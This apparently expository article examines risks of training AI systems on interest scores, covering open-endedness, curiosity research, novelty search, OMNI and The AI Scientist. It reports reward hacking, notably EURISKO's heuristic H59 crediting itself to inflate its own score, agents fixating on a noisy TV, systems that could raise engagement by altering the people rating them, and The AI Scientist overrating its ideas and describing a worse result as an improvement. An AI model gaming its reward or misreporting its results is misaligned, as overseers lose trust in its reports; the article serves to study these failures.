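# Risks of training AI systems to optimise what humans find interesting

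## What it means to train a system on interest

Developers train or steer some AI systems with an interest score, which is any number that stands for how interesting an output, a task or an idea is. Researchers who build programs meant to keep discovering things use interest scores to choose what the program tries next. Others use them to rank research ideas, or to tune chatbots on what users respond to.

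A program that has to pick its own tasks needs a score of this kind. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent (a program that acts in an environment and learns from the results) that gets stuck rearranging silverware. Each slightly new layout is a task that the agent has not mastered but could master with practice, and the supply of layouts never runs out. Choosing tasks at random does not solve the problem, because most tasks in a large environment are too hard for the agent at any given moment. An automatic curriculum, a method by which a system chooses or generates its own next training tasks, can do better by following learning progress, which is how fast the learner is currently improving on a task. That rule screens out what the agent can already do and what it cannot yet begin to learn, but it still allows the silverware tasks, because the agent keeps improving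 at them. A person cannot write out the right order of tasks by hand either when there are infinitely many tasks and the right one depends on the agent's current skill. The developer needs a further criterion for choosing which learnable tasks the agent should spend time on.

### Open-endedness, and what its definition leaves out

The ambition behind such agents is usually called open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. Artifacts can be scientific papers, game strategies, aircraft designs or anything else that comes in a series. The observer watches the series and tries to predict later artifacts.

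Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t artifacts. The two conditions are then:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T for which L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

An observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given item, but if they stopped learning today, they would always find a later item that was harder to predict.

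A television showing random noise illustrates why both novelty and learnability are required. Once a viewer has learned the statistics of the static, it fails the novelty condition: nothing on the screen is new in the relevant sense, because the remaining randomness averages out of the expected error. If a remote control instead switches the set at intervals to an arbitrary new pattern, each switch may surprise the viewer. But the learnability condition fails, because the old channels carry no information about the next one and the viewer never gets better at predicting it.

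The definition depends heavily on who is watching. A mouse shown a stream of aircraft designs would find them new but learn nothing from them. An engineering student would also find them new and would learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand them and find nothing new. The definition also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which its novelty starts to level off.

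Both conditions compare one prediction error with another, and neither measures what an output is good for once somebody checks or uses it. A system could satisfy both by producing ever stranger proteins, where each family teaches a biochemist something about the next, even if none of the proteins does anything. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system may end up producing obscure theorems and useless molecules. How to direct such a system while keeping it open-ended is, in their view, an unsolved problem.

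The conditions do allow for what the observer cares about, through the choice of loss, the rule that decides which prediction errors count. A research student reading another laboratory's papers ignores the typeface and attends to the method, so errors about the typeface don't count and errors about the method count a good deal. Having the biochemist care only about what each protein binds to does less to account for worth than it seems to, because the conditions would still concern how predictable the binding is. A run of proteins that stuck to the wrong targets could meet them if the binding became less and less predictable in ways that gradually became intelligible.

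The game of Go provides a real example of the gap, showing that a system can keep surprising and teaching its observers while whole regions of the problem stay unexplored. AlphaGo, a program that learned partly by playing against itself, is one of the paper's clearest examples of an open-ended system. Its later strategies surprised expert players, who could then improve by studying them. But other researchers looked for weaknesses in reimplementations of its successor, AlphaZero, and found ways to beat them that were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

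Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found the same limit when studying safety. They tried to use the definition of Hughes and colleagues to express whether a system's products agree with human values, but had to add a separate loss because such agreement cannot be defined from novelty and learnability alone. They also point out that approving of today's artifacts does not guarantee that later ones will be acceptable, since by construction these look less and less like anything the observer has approved.

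### What makes people interested

If the definition lets a human observer decide what counts as interesting, what it covers depends largely on what people find interesting. Psychologists have studied this since the mid-twentieth century, and their accounts overlap but do not fully agree.

Daniel Berlyne, whose work began the modern study of curiosity, showed in experiments that rats and humans are drawn to things they have not met before, and proposed that this attraction fades with exposure. He later argued that moderate complexity or incongruity attracts most strongly. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, trace two families of theory to these ideas, one based on novelty and the other on moderate complexity, and find experimental support for each. In studies with trivia questions, for example, people were most curious about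 answers they were moderately confident of, which theories based on novelty alone do not predict.

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a kind of deprivation in which a person notices a gap in what they know and is bothered by it until something fills it. The theory was meant to account for puzzling features of curiosity, including its intensity, its link with impulsive behaviour and its tendency to disappoint once satisfied. The last of these matters for training because a score taken when a person wants to know something can be high even if the answer turns out to be worth little to them.

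Later experiments support the distinction between wanting information and having a use for it. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports five online studies with 2,361 participants, who were offered either the answer to a riddle or their own result on a test. Neither would help them make a decision. People wanted the information more when the question seemed more important and when it had come up more recently, and they wanted their test results more when they expected good news. The researchers' model therefore treats the demand for information as the sum of three parts: its usefulness for making decisions, curiosity, and a wish to dwell on pleasant beliefs and avoid unpleasant ones.

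In the most compact account, the psychologist Paul Silvia describes interest as an emotion that follows from two quick appraisals, that something is new or complex and that one can understand it. Something new is interesting if it is neither too hard nor too easy to grasp. These appraisals closely resemble Hughes and colleagues' two conditions, with comprehensibility in place of learnability. The resemblance suggests that their definition captures a good part of what people mean by "interest", and also that it has the same omission as Silvia's.

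Silvia's account seems too simple outside the laboratory. Dukes, Audrin and colleagues (2024) compared it with a five-appraisal model in *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type*, which reports four studies with 993 participants. They questioned people who were reading passages from a book, leaving cinemas and ice-hockey matches, keeping diaries, or recalling a recent interesting event in an online study. Relevance to the person's own goals predicted interest in every study once the researchers included it. In the online study, Silvia's two-appraisal model explained under 1 per cent of the variation and the five-appraisal model explained 18 per cent, but that study measured the intensity of the remembered emotion, which is only roughly the same as interest.

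Goal relevance comes closer to usefulness than anything else in these accounts, but it measures only how relevant something seems to the person at the time. An alarming rumour about one's employer would score highly whether or not it was true. Dukes and colleagues also found signs that interest comes in several types. They tentatively label one of these morbid interest, which is high in novelty and comparatively high in conflict with norms, and give the example of a driver who slows down to look at a crash. A system rewarded for any type of human interest would be rewarded for eliciting morbid interest too.

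Under all of these theories, something can be interesting without being true. A false answer closes an information gap as well as a true one if the person believes it, and a false claim can be new and easy to follow.

Dubey and Griffiths offer the best reason to resist a wholly pessimistic reading. They start by asking what curiosity should do for an agent that has more things to learn about than time, will meet some of them again, and is rewarded each time it then responds correctly. Such an agent should explore whatever adds most to the value of its knowledge. Depending on the environment, that means either the most unfamiliar things or the moderately familiar ones, which would explain why experiments had supported both families of theory. They propose that curiosity is the mechanism by which people approximate this policy, though they don't claim that it always succeeds. They also note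 that an agent driven purely by learning progress would give no priority to what is useful or easy to learn, so it would have the cutlery problem too.

If they are right, interest roughly tracks usefulness because of how the surrounding world is arranged. It is not guaranteed to do so when another party selects material because it arouses interest.

### From interest to a training signal

Most of these systems are trained by reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that earned more reward more likely. In a game, the reward can be the final result. For qualities that no rule can compute, such as whether an answer is helpful, developers often train a reward model to predict human approval or choice, and use its prediction as the reward.

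Either way, the reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Proxies tend to become less reliable when a system is optimised hard against them, which is known as Goodhart's law. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for novelty, which may produce masses of trivial solutions that differ only superficially.

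An interest score approximates what people would find interesting, and their interest is at best an approximation of what is good for them or valuable more generally. Even a score that matched human interest perfectly would still not measure whether a theorem mattered or a medical claim was correct.

Hughes and colleagues call the component inside the system that does the scoring a proxy observer. It guides the system towards things the real observer outside will find novel and learnable. Developers have built proxy observers in quite different ways, and sometimes they do without one and take the score directly from the outside observer's behaviour.

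| Source of the interest score | How the number arises | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | A calculation on the outputs or the learner's record, such as distance from earlier outputs or recent improvement | Whether the difference matters to anybody |
| Language-model judge | A language model rates or compares candidates, drawing on the human writing it was trained on | Whether people would agree, and whether the candidate works |
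| Model fitted to past human choices | Developers train a model to predict citations, votes or preferences | Why people chose as they did, and whether they would choose the same way among unfamiliar outputs |
| Live reactions | The system records clicks, replies, ratings or continued use as people respond | Whether the attention did the person any good |

In practice, these kinds of score can overlap, because one can be used to produce another. For example, a developer can collect live reactions for a month, fit a reward model to them, and train the system on the reward model's predictions.

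Live reactions differ from the rest because the system can change the person who gives them. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system being judged. Otherwise, an observer could find any system open-ended by ignoring its output and substituting something else. Nothing holds a person who uses a chatbot every day to a standard fixed in advance. The outputs that the person scores can change what they want, believe or feel drawn to, and so change later scores. The system can then gain reward either by producing better material or by altering the person who rates it, and nobody can tell from the score alone which has happened.

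That possibility raises the question of when training on an interest score becomes engagement exploitation. Engagement is measured attention or use, such as clicks, replies, session length and return visits. Engagement exploitation means raising engagement in ways that do not serve the person, such as flattery, false claims or compulsion. A second question is how to keep a system that searches for interesting things working on useful ones, without taking away the freedom to explore that made it worth building. This question applies even to a system with no audience to exploit, like the agent with its silverware.

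## Scores for novelty and learning progress

The agent stuck on its silverware was following a hand-written score, the oldest kind of interest score. Researchers have written such scores since the 1970s, as collections of rules or as a single formula. Almost none of them depends on how people react to the output, so a program cannot raise its score by flattering or misleading anyone. The usual failure is that the program wastes time on things nobody could learn from, or on an endless supply of trivial ones. In one early case, a program's rule also tampered with the records that determined its own score.

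### AM and EURISKO

In *AM*, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1976) described a program, also called AM, that explored elementary mathematics without any problem to solve. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept had a record with about two dozen slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them empty at first. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, with reasons for doing each one. It repeatedly picked the task with the best reasons and applied the relevant heuristics, which filled in slots, proposed further tasks or defined new concepts. It discarded uninteresting concepts, kept mildly interesting ones as notes in another concept's record, and gave very interesting ones their own records.

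The ratings came from heuristics that Lenat had written. One raised the interest rating of any operation whose inputs and outputs are the same kind of thing, such as squaring, which turns a number into another number. AM also gave new concepts a numerical rating of their worth, often based on the ratings of the concepts it had built them from. For example, when AM defined squaring as multiplying a number by itself, squaring started with the 600 points that multiplication had at the time. Another heuristic directed AM to look for inputs that give extreme results. When AM applied it to the operation that lists a number's divisors, it found numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.

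*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) reports that AM defined 200 new concepts in its longest run, which took an hour of computing time, and that about half of them were reasonable. It reached the natural numbers, arithmetic, the fact that every number factors into primes in only one way, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The quality of its concepts then fell. For instance, AM defined the set of numbers that are both odd and even, which is empty. Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat, writes in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts dropped from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent. Lenat attributed the drop to the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which worked poorly for numbers. Adding new heuristics for numbers raised the share only slightly.

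In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gave a further reason to be cautious about AM's early success. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, which is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. The interest rules were therefore choosing from concepts that were already often useful, so AM's early record probably overstates what the rules could do elsewhere.

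Simple formulas for mathematical interest remain common, and researchers can now check them against mathematicians' choices. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. One popular formula divides the length of a proof by the length of the statement, so a short claim with a long proof scores highly. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same subfield, this formula ranked the listed one higher 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A measure of how many layers of earlier results the theorem depends on reached 72.5 per cent. A weighted combination of features, including novelty and the statement's improbability under two language models, reached 78.3 per cent. However, Gangloff fitted the weights to the contributors'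 choices, so this last score is not purely hand-written.

Lenat responded to AM's decline by writing a second program, EURISKO, which could rate and rewrite its own heuristics as well as its concepts. It stored a score called Worth, between 0 and 1000, for every concept and heuristic. This score could differ from how useful the concept or heuristic actually was. Worth stayed close to actual usefulness when EURISKO designed fleets for the war game Traveller, because the program could test each design in simulated battles. Energy guns began with a Worth of 500, but ships could carry enough armour to make them harmless. Fleets that relied on energy guns kept losing, and the guns' Worth fell to 100. EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, although Lenat had helped by weeding out mistakes and claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

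EURISKO's heuristics for making discoveries were not tested in battles. One of the first that the program wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth close to the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, so they could have altered any ordinary safeguard as well. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to where they could not alter it.

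EURISKO also made limited use of human reactions. It guessed its users' professions and tastes from what they typed, and could use these guesses when choosing topics. Lenat wanted it to make a good first impression because he needed outside experts to keep working with it. But these user models were rudimentary, and H59 did not depend on them.

### Novelty search

Rules like AM's need rewriting for each new subject. A more general approach is to reward a program for behaving differently from anything that came before it. Novelty search, which dates from 2008, does this with a population of candidate programs. The computer scores every candidate, makes altered copies of the highest scorers, and repeats the process many times. The score of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

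ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x among the current candidates and an archive of past ones that were novel when they appeared. The designer chooses k and the distance measure.

Rewarding novelty might help a two-legged robot learn to walk. Novelty search rewards the robot for falling over in a new way, whether or not the fall brings it closer to walking. After it has used up the easy ways of falling, it can do something new only by staying upright for a while. A score for distance travelled might instead favour whichever robot fell furthest forward, and falling further may not lead to walking.

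The method's inventors tested this idea with simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends that lead close to the goal. They compared ordinary evolution, which rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, with novelty search, which rewarded them for finishing far from where others had finished. On the harder of two maps, ordinary evolution found a robot that could reach the goal in 3 of 40 runs. Selecting robots at random succeeded in 4 runs, and novelty search succeeded in 39.

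The result depended on the maze's outer walls. They limit where robots can finish, so a robot has to learn to steer around obstacles to reach new places. When the inventors removed two of the walls, robots could drive off into empty space, where every slightly different heading ends somewhere new. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 for ordinary evolution. The large number of possible behaviours did not cause this failure by itself, since novelty search still worked well in the enclosed maze when the inventors compared robots by 200 points along their paths. It failed when robots could easily behave differently without learning to navigate mazes.

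The formula also relies on human judgement more than it appears to. The inventors compared robots by where they finished because the goal was to reach a particular place. A measure based on wheel speed, for example, would have rewarded different robots. Later methods, known as quality-diversity search, score candidates on performance as well as novelty.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

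An older formula avoids the need to choose a distance by treating whatever the learner predicts badly as new to it. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that trains a model of its surroundings and earns reward wherever the model is wrong. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward as

r = e(s, a | θₜ)

where e is the error that the current model, θₜ, makes when it predicts what will follow action a in situation s. As the model learns about one place the reward there dries up, and the agent does better by going elsewhere.

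This can work surprisingly well. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, without letting the agents learn from the game score. One version still collected more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict the longer a game lasts, and losing resets the wall to its familiar starting state. The agent scored points and avoided losing because both led to less predictable scenes. When curious agents played both sides of the tennis game Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the software running the game.

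Burda and colleagues suggest that prediction error suits these games because designers build them to lead players from one new thing to the next. This resembles Dubey and Griffiths' argument that curiosity helps in the right environments, and it implies that curiosity may not help elsewhere. In a few of the games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

Randomness causes a more basic problem, because an agent's prediction errors about truly random events never go away. The usual example is again a television showing random pictures, known here as the "noisy TV". Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in the ordinary games, so they built a maze of nine rooms to test for it, with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents that also earned reward for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The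 researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran for long enough.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes an agent's watching the television as reward hacking. Watching gives the agent no information it can use later, but the prediction error is highest there and never falls. The same thing can happen without true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that an event can follow strict rules and still be unpredictable to an agent that has too weak a model or sees only part of its surroundings.

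One attempted fix is to measure prediction error only on the parts of the scene that the agent can affect, so that the agent ignores background static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails once the agent has a remote control, as it did in the maze, because the agent's actions then affect the noise.

### Rewarding improvement

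Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the agent for getting better at prediction:

r = e(s, a | θₜ) − e(s, a | θₜ₊₁)

The second term is the error on the same event after the model has learned from it. Random static scores zero on average, because studying it does not help the agent predict the next picture. Something the agent can already predict perfectly also scores zero.

Schmidhuber later developed the idea in terms of compression. A person who notices a pattern in some data can store the data in fewer bits. Copying out 1,000 alternating noughts and ones takes 1,000 bits, but an instruction to alternate them might take 50. Compression progress is the saving from noticing the pattern, here 950 bits, and the learner can make this saving only once. A typical random string offers no saving, however long anyone studies it. On this view, something is interesting while the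 observer is beginning to grasp a regularity in it. Hughes and colleagues' learnability condition is much the same idea.

In practice, the improvement from a single learning step is a noisy signal. Bhaskara and Wang compared several scores on a grid of 900 cells, each of which showed the agent a picture made of 200 binary pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always showed the same picture. In the other half, every visit produced a new random one. After 35,000 steps they measured the model's average error on the fixed pictures:

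| What the agent earned reward for | Final error on the learnable half (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement in prediction | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the error that will always remain | 1.86 |

A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that chased prediction error learned almost nothing about the fixed pictures. The agent rewarded for improvement avoided most of this problem but still did worse than one that moved at random. The best-performing score, Bhaskara and Wang's own, uses a second network to estimate the lowest error achievable for each cell and subtracts that estimate from the current error. Random movement was an unusually strong baseline here because the grid had no obstacles and an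 agent could easily drift into the learnable half. It is not known whether the ranking would be the same in a larger and more complicated world.

Automatic curricula usually reduce the noise by averaging over many attempts. The measure that Zhang and colleagues adapted, from a 2021 curriculum by Kanitscheider and colleagues, keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task. If p is the success rate at the latest test, F the fast average, S the slow one and α a number between 0 and 1, then after each test:

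- F becomes (1 − α) × F + α × p
- S becomes (1 − α) × S + α × F, using the new value of F
- learning progress is the gap |F − S|

Suppose α is 0.5, both averages are 0.4, and the agent's success rate jumps to 0.8. The fast average rises to 0.6 and the slow one to 0.5, so learning progress, the gap between them, is 0.1. If the success rate then stays at 0.8, both averages approach 0.8 and the gap closes. The gap counts as learning progress whichever average is higher, so the curriculum also returns to tasks the agent is forgetting. The full version rescales both averages before comparing them to give more weight to changes on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds.

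An invented example shows how the scores differ. An agent watches three screens, each with 100 black or white squares, and tries to predict the next picture. It succeeds if it gets at most 25 squares wrong. One screen shows static, another repeats a short loop that the agent has mastered, and the last shows a shape moving by a rule that the agent has half learned. A picture's novelty is the average number of squares by which it differs from the three most similar earlier pictures.

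| Score | Static | Mastered loop | Half-learned shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | (37 + 39 + 41) / 3 = 39 | 0 | (8 + 10 + 12) / 3 = 10 |
| Prediction error | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Fall in prediction error since the last test | 50 − 50 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 27 − 20 = 7 |
| Learning progress in success rate | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |

An agent rewarded for novelty or prediction error goes to the static. It goes to the screen where it has something to learn only if it is rewarded according to one of the two measures of improvement.

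### Learnable but trivial

A fourth screen could show the same shape moving in mirror image. If the agent needs practice to predict it, its learning progress could also be 0.1, and the formula gives no reason to prefer a more useful task. Further screens could show the shape upside down, slightly larger or one square to the left. The silverware tasks are an example of the same problem in a more complex environment.

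Trivial variants hold an agent's attention only while its learning fails to carry over from one to the next. A learner that generalised well would master a few mirror images and then predict the next one at the first attempt, so its learning progress on new variants would fall to zero. A more capable learner should therefore move on from many trivial variants sooner. But generalising well does not help when each task requires new learning and none of that learning is useful. For example, an agent could make steady progress by memorising one telephone directory after another.

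Bhaskara and Wang's experiment contains a mild version of this. The agent with the best score had learned the most about 450 cells of arbitrary pixels. That was a fair test of whether it could tell learnable things from noise, but the pictures had no other use. *BAMDP Shaping* makes a similar point about exploration bonuses. Even a bonus that doesn't trap an agent in front of a television flipping between a few preset images could trap it forever in front of one that keeps showing new images.

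A developer could try subtracting points for tasks that resemble earlier ones. But as with novelty search, somebody would have to specify which resemblances matter in every domain the agent might enter. A new arrangement of forks differs from the last one in many measurable ways, and a person dismisses it because none of those differences matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept learning progress to find tasks the agent could learn, and used a language model to pick out the ones worth learning.

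## Language models as judges of what is interesting

Zhang and colleagues' method, OMNI, uses a language model as the judge because people often write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their writing might recognise a dull task without anyone defining dullness. Researchers have since applied the same approach to robot training, research ideas and mathematical conjectures. These later systems differ considerably in how they use the model's judgements.

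### How OMNI works

OMNI first gives each task a weight based on learning progress. It then sorts the tasks into an interesting set and a boring set:

1. The program finds the unsorted task at which the agent succeeds most often and puts it in the interesting set.
2. It gives the language model a prompt that lists everything in the interesting set as tasks the agent does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting.
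3. It moves any task that the model labels boring into the boring set.
4. It repeats these steps until it has sorted every task.

Finally, it multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales the weights into probabilities. For example, if the agent is best at collecting wood, that task automatically counts as interesting. The model should then label "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring, and placing a table might be the next task to enter the interesting set.

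If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all showed the same learning progress, the boring tasks would get 90/105, or 86 per cent, of the agent's practice without the judge, but only 0.09/15.09, or 0.6 per cent, with it.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They chose 15 tasks to count as interesting, such as making an iron pickaxe, and added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats like "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 impossible ones. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting. In BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions such as "go to a red ball", GPT-4 judged 1,364 tasks, each made by joining up to five instructions.

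The third environment was AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with an unlimited supply of possible tasks. There GPT-4 also invented the tasks. Given lists of what the agent could and could not yet do, it proposed three new tasks at a time, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs with different random seeds. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 per cent in the kitchen.

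| Environment | OMNI | Learning progress alone | Tasks chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| AI2-THOR | 13 | 2 | 0 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, even though they hardly practised them. Roughly 68 of the 82 tasks they learned were repeats, compared with 46 of 55 for agents trained using learning progress alone. An agent that can reliably collect one piece of wood has presumably learned most of what it needs to collect several.

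The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The two comparison methods drew on randomly generated tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing some bread. Most were too hard for the agent. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version in which GPT-4 proposed tasks of suitable difficulty without regard to interest, so judgements of interest may have contributed little to OMNI's lead there.

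### What the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with an "oracle", a rule they wrote by hand to define which tasks were interesting. In Crafter and BabyAI, agents trained with the judge did about as well as agents trained with the oracle. The researchers took this as evidence that language models capture key aspects of what people find interesting. But they did not collect ratings from anyone else, so the experiment shows only that the judge worked about as well as their own rule.

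In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues had also more or less told GPT-3 that repeats are boring. The prompt included three worked examples, including one in which the agent can already collect wood and the sample answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as boring and every other task as interesting. The 90 boring tasks followed the same pattern, so GPT-3 only had to extend it to other materials and larger numbers. The kitchen prompt contained no examples, but they had no oracle for the kitchen.

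In the main Crafter experiment, a simple formula produced results statistically indistinguishable from GPT-3's. The formula used sentence embeddings, which turn each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions are close together. It treated tasks in the same cluster as repeats of one another.

GPT-3 did better once the task set included 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". An agent that can already do both parts has little to gain from practising them together. The formula could miss this because the description of a compound task reads quite differently from that of either part. This is the best evidence in the paper that a language model can improve on a hand-written score for novelty.

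In another variation, the researchers added tasks with the same goal but different wording, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the rewordings as boring, as most people probably would, but the agent could not understand English and had to learn each phrase from scratch. OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks in this setting, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 with the oracle. The figure rose to 393 after the researchers added a note to the prompt explaining that the agent did not recognise synonyms. GPT-3's first labels were a reasonable guess about what humans find interesting but a poor guide to what this agent needed. The oracle made GPT-3's mistake easy to find, but developers may not be able to write an oracle for more complicated environments.

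Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law against earlier formulas for interest, and they think it also applies to a learned judge. They expect any such model to show faults once a system optimises against it. For example, if developers fine-tuned a task generator to produce whatever the judge rated as interesting, the judge's ratings might stop being a good indicator of interest. They suggest correcting the judge with new human ratings as often as necessary.

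OMNI puts little optimisation pressure on its judge. In Crafter, the judge sorts a fixed list of tasks, and the agent earns reward for completing a task whether or not the judge labels it interesting. OMNI also uses learning progress to choose tasks, so the agent gets little practice on a task at which it is not improving, even if the judge labels that task interesting. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a system earned reward for the judge's approval.

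### OMNI-EPIC and tasks written in code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from choosing tasks to building the worlds they take place in. A language model takes some similar past tasks, including ones the agent failed, and describes a new task meant to be learnable and interesting. It then writes a program that simulates the surroundings and calculates the agent's reward. A second judge compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new. If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it, and more model-written code checks whether the robot has succeeded. If the robot fails, the system revises the task a limited number of times before recording it as a failure.

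The record of failures affects which tasks the first model proposes next. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the pushing. In the same run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge rejected only one task. Most of the selection therefore happened when the first model proposed tasks or when the robot tried to learn them.

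Faldor and colleagues also ran the comparison that the kitchen experiment lacked, by removing the request for interesting tasks from the prompts and switching off the second judge. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks than this reduced version. It also scored higher on a measure of progress that counts tasks which are new, suitably difficult, eventually solved and interesting. However, a language model decides which tasks count as interesting, so the measure favours a system that already uses a language model to select interesting tasks. The result for variety does not have this problem, but variety is better evidence that tasks are new than that they are worthwhile.

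A longer run of 200 rounds produced the most striking range of tasks, but it involved no training. The researchers assumed that the robot would solve every task. Several tasks involved fetching an object and bringing it back, with differences in the setting, the number of objects and the time limit. Faldor and colleagues call these interesting variations and suggest that they could make agents more adaptable. A less sympathetic reader might see a few of them as trivial changes to the same task. The run can't show which view is right, because no robot learned anything from the tasks.

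After the judge's verdict, a program has to run, a robot has to learn and a success check has to pass before a skill joins the final collection. In a study with 50 participants, people's assessments of whether the robot had done what the task described matched the success check 72.7 per cent of the time. This figure does not measure whether the task was interesting. Faldor and colleagues used code for the check because models that interpret images were not yet accurate enough. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) used such models to inspect what agents had learned.

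### Research ideas with self-assigned scores

When a language model selects research ideas, the results can reach human readers, whereas a robot that practises a dull task wastes some computing time. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that invents ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments and writes the papers. The model that proposes each idea also rates the idea's interestingness, feasibility and novelty from 1 to 10.

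The paper's main example is an idea for improving diffusion models, a type of model that generates data such as images. The AI Scientist gave the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for each of the other qualities. An automated reviewer, also a language model, later gave the finished paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to overestimate its ideas. But the two scores measure different things, since a good idea can lead to a weak paper. The researchers thought the direction interesting and well motivated, and the reviewer marked the paper down partly for using simple datasets, a restriction Lu and colleagues had imposed. The researchers were less convinced by the generated paper's explanation of why the method worked. That paper also described a result that had worsened from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

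After the rating, the model searches the scientific literature and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work. This is a weak filter, because each model decides whether its own ideas are new. In the diffusion experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged 49 of its 51 ideas to be new. Running the experiments eliminated more ideas, leaving 38 of the 49. The resulting papers scored 3.82 on average, while papers accepted at a leading conference average about 6 from human reviewers.

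The automated reviewer, which comes last, is lenient. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of it on papers with known conference decisions. It wrongly accepted 45 per cent of the rejected papers, compared with 17 per cent for human reviewers in an earlier experiment on different papers. But it was much less likely than people to reject a good paper, so its overall accuracy was similar to theirs. If the system overrates its own ideas, a reviewer that accepts too many weak papers will do little to correct this.

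The newer version of The AI Scientist still uses a language model to choose what to explore, but it relies less on a single number and takes some experimental results into account. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) prompts a model for ideas "resembling exciting grant proposals", gives it a literature search tool and instructs it to consider the quality, novelty and feasibility of each proposal. The system then tries many versions of the experiments, and GPT-4o chooses which ones to develop further based on measured performance, the course of training and the quality of the graphs.

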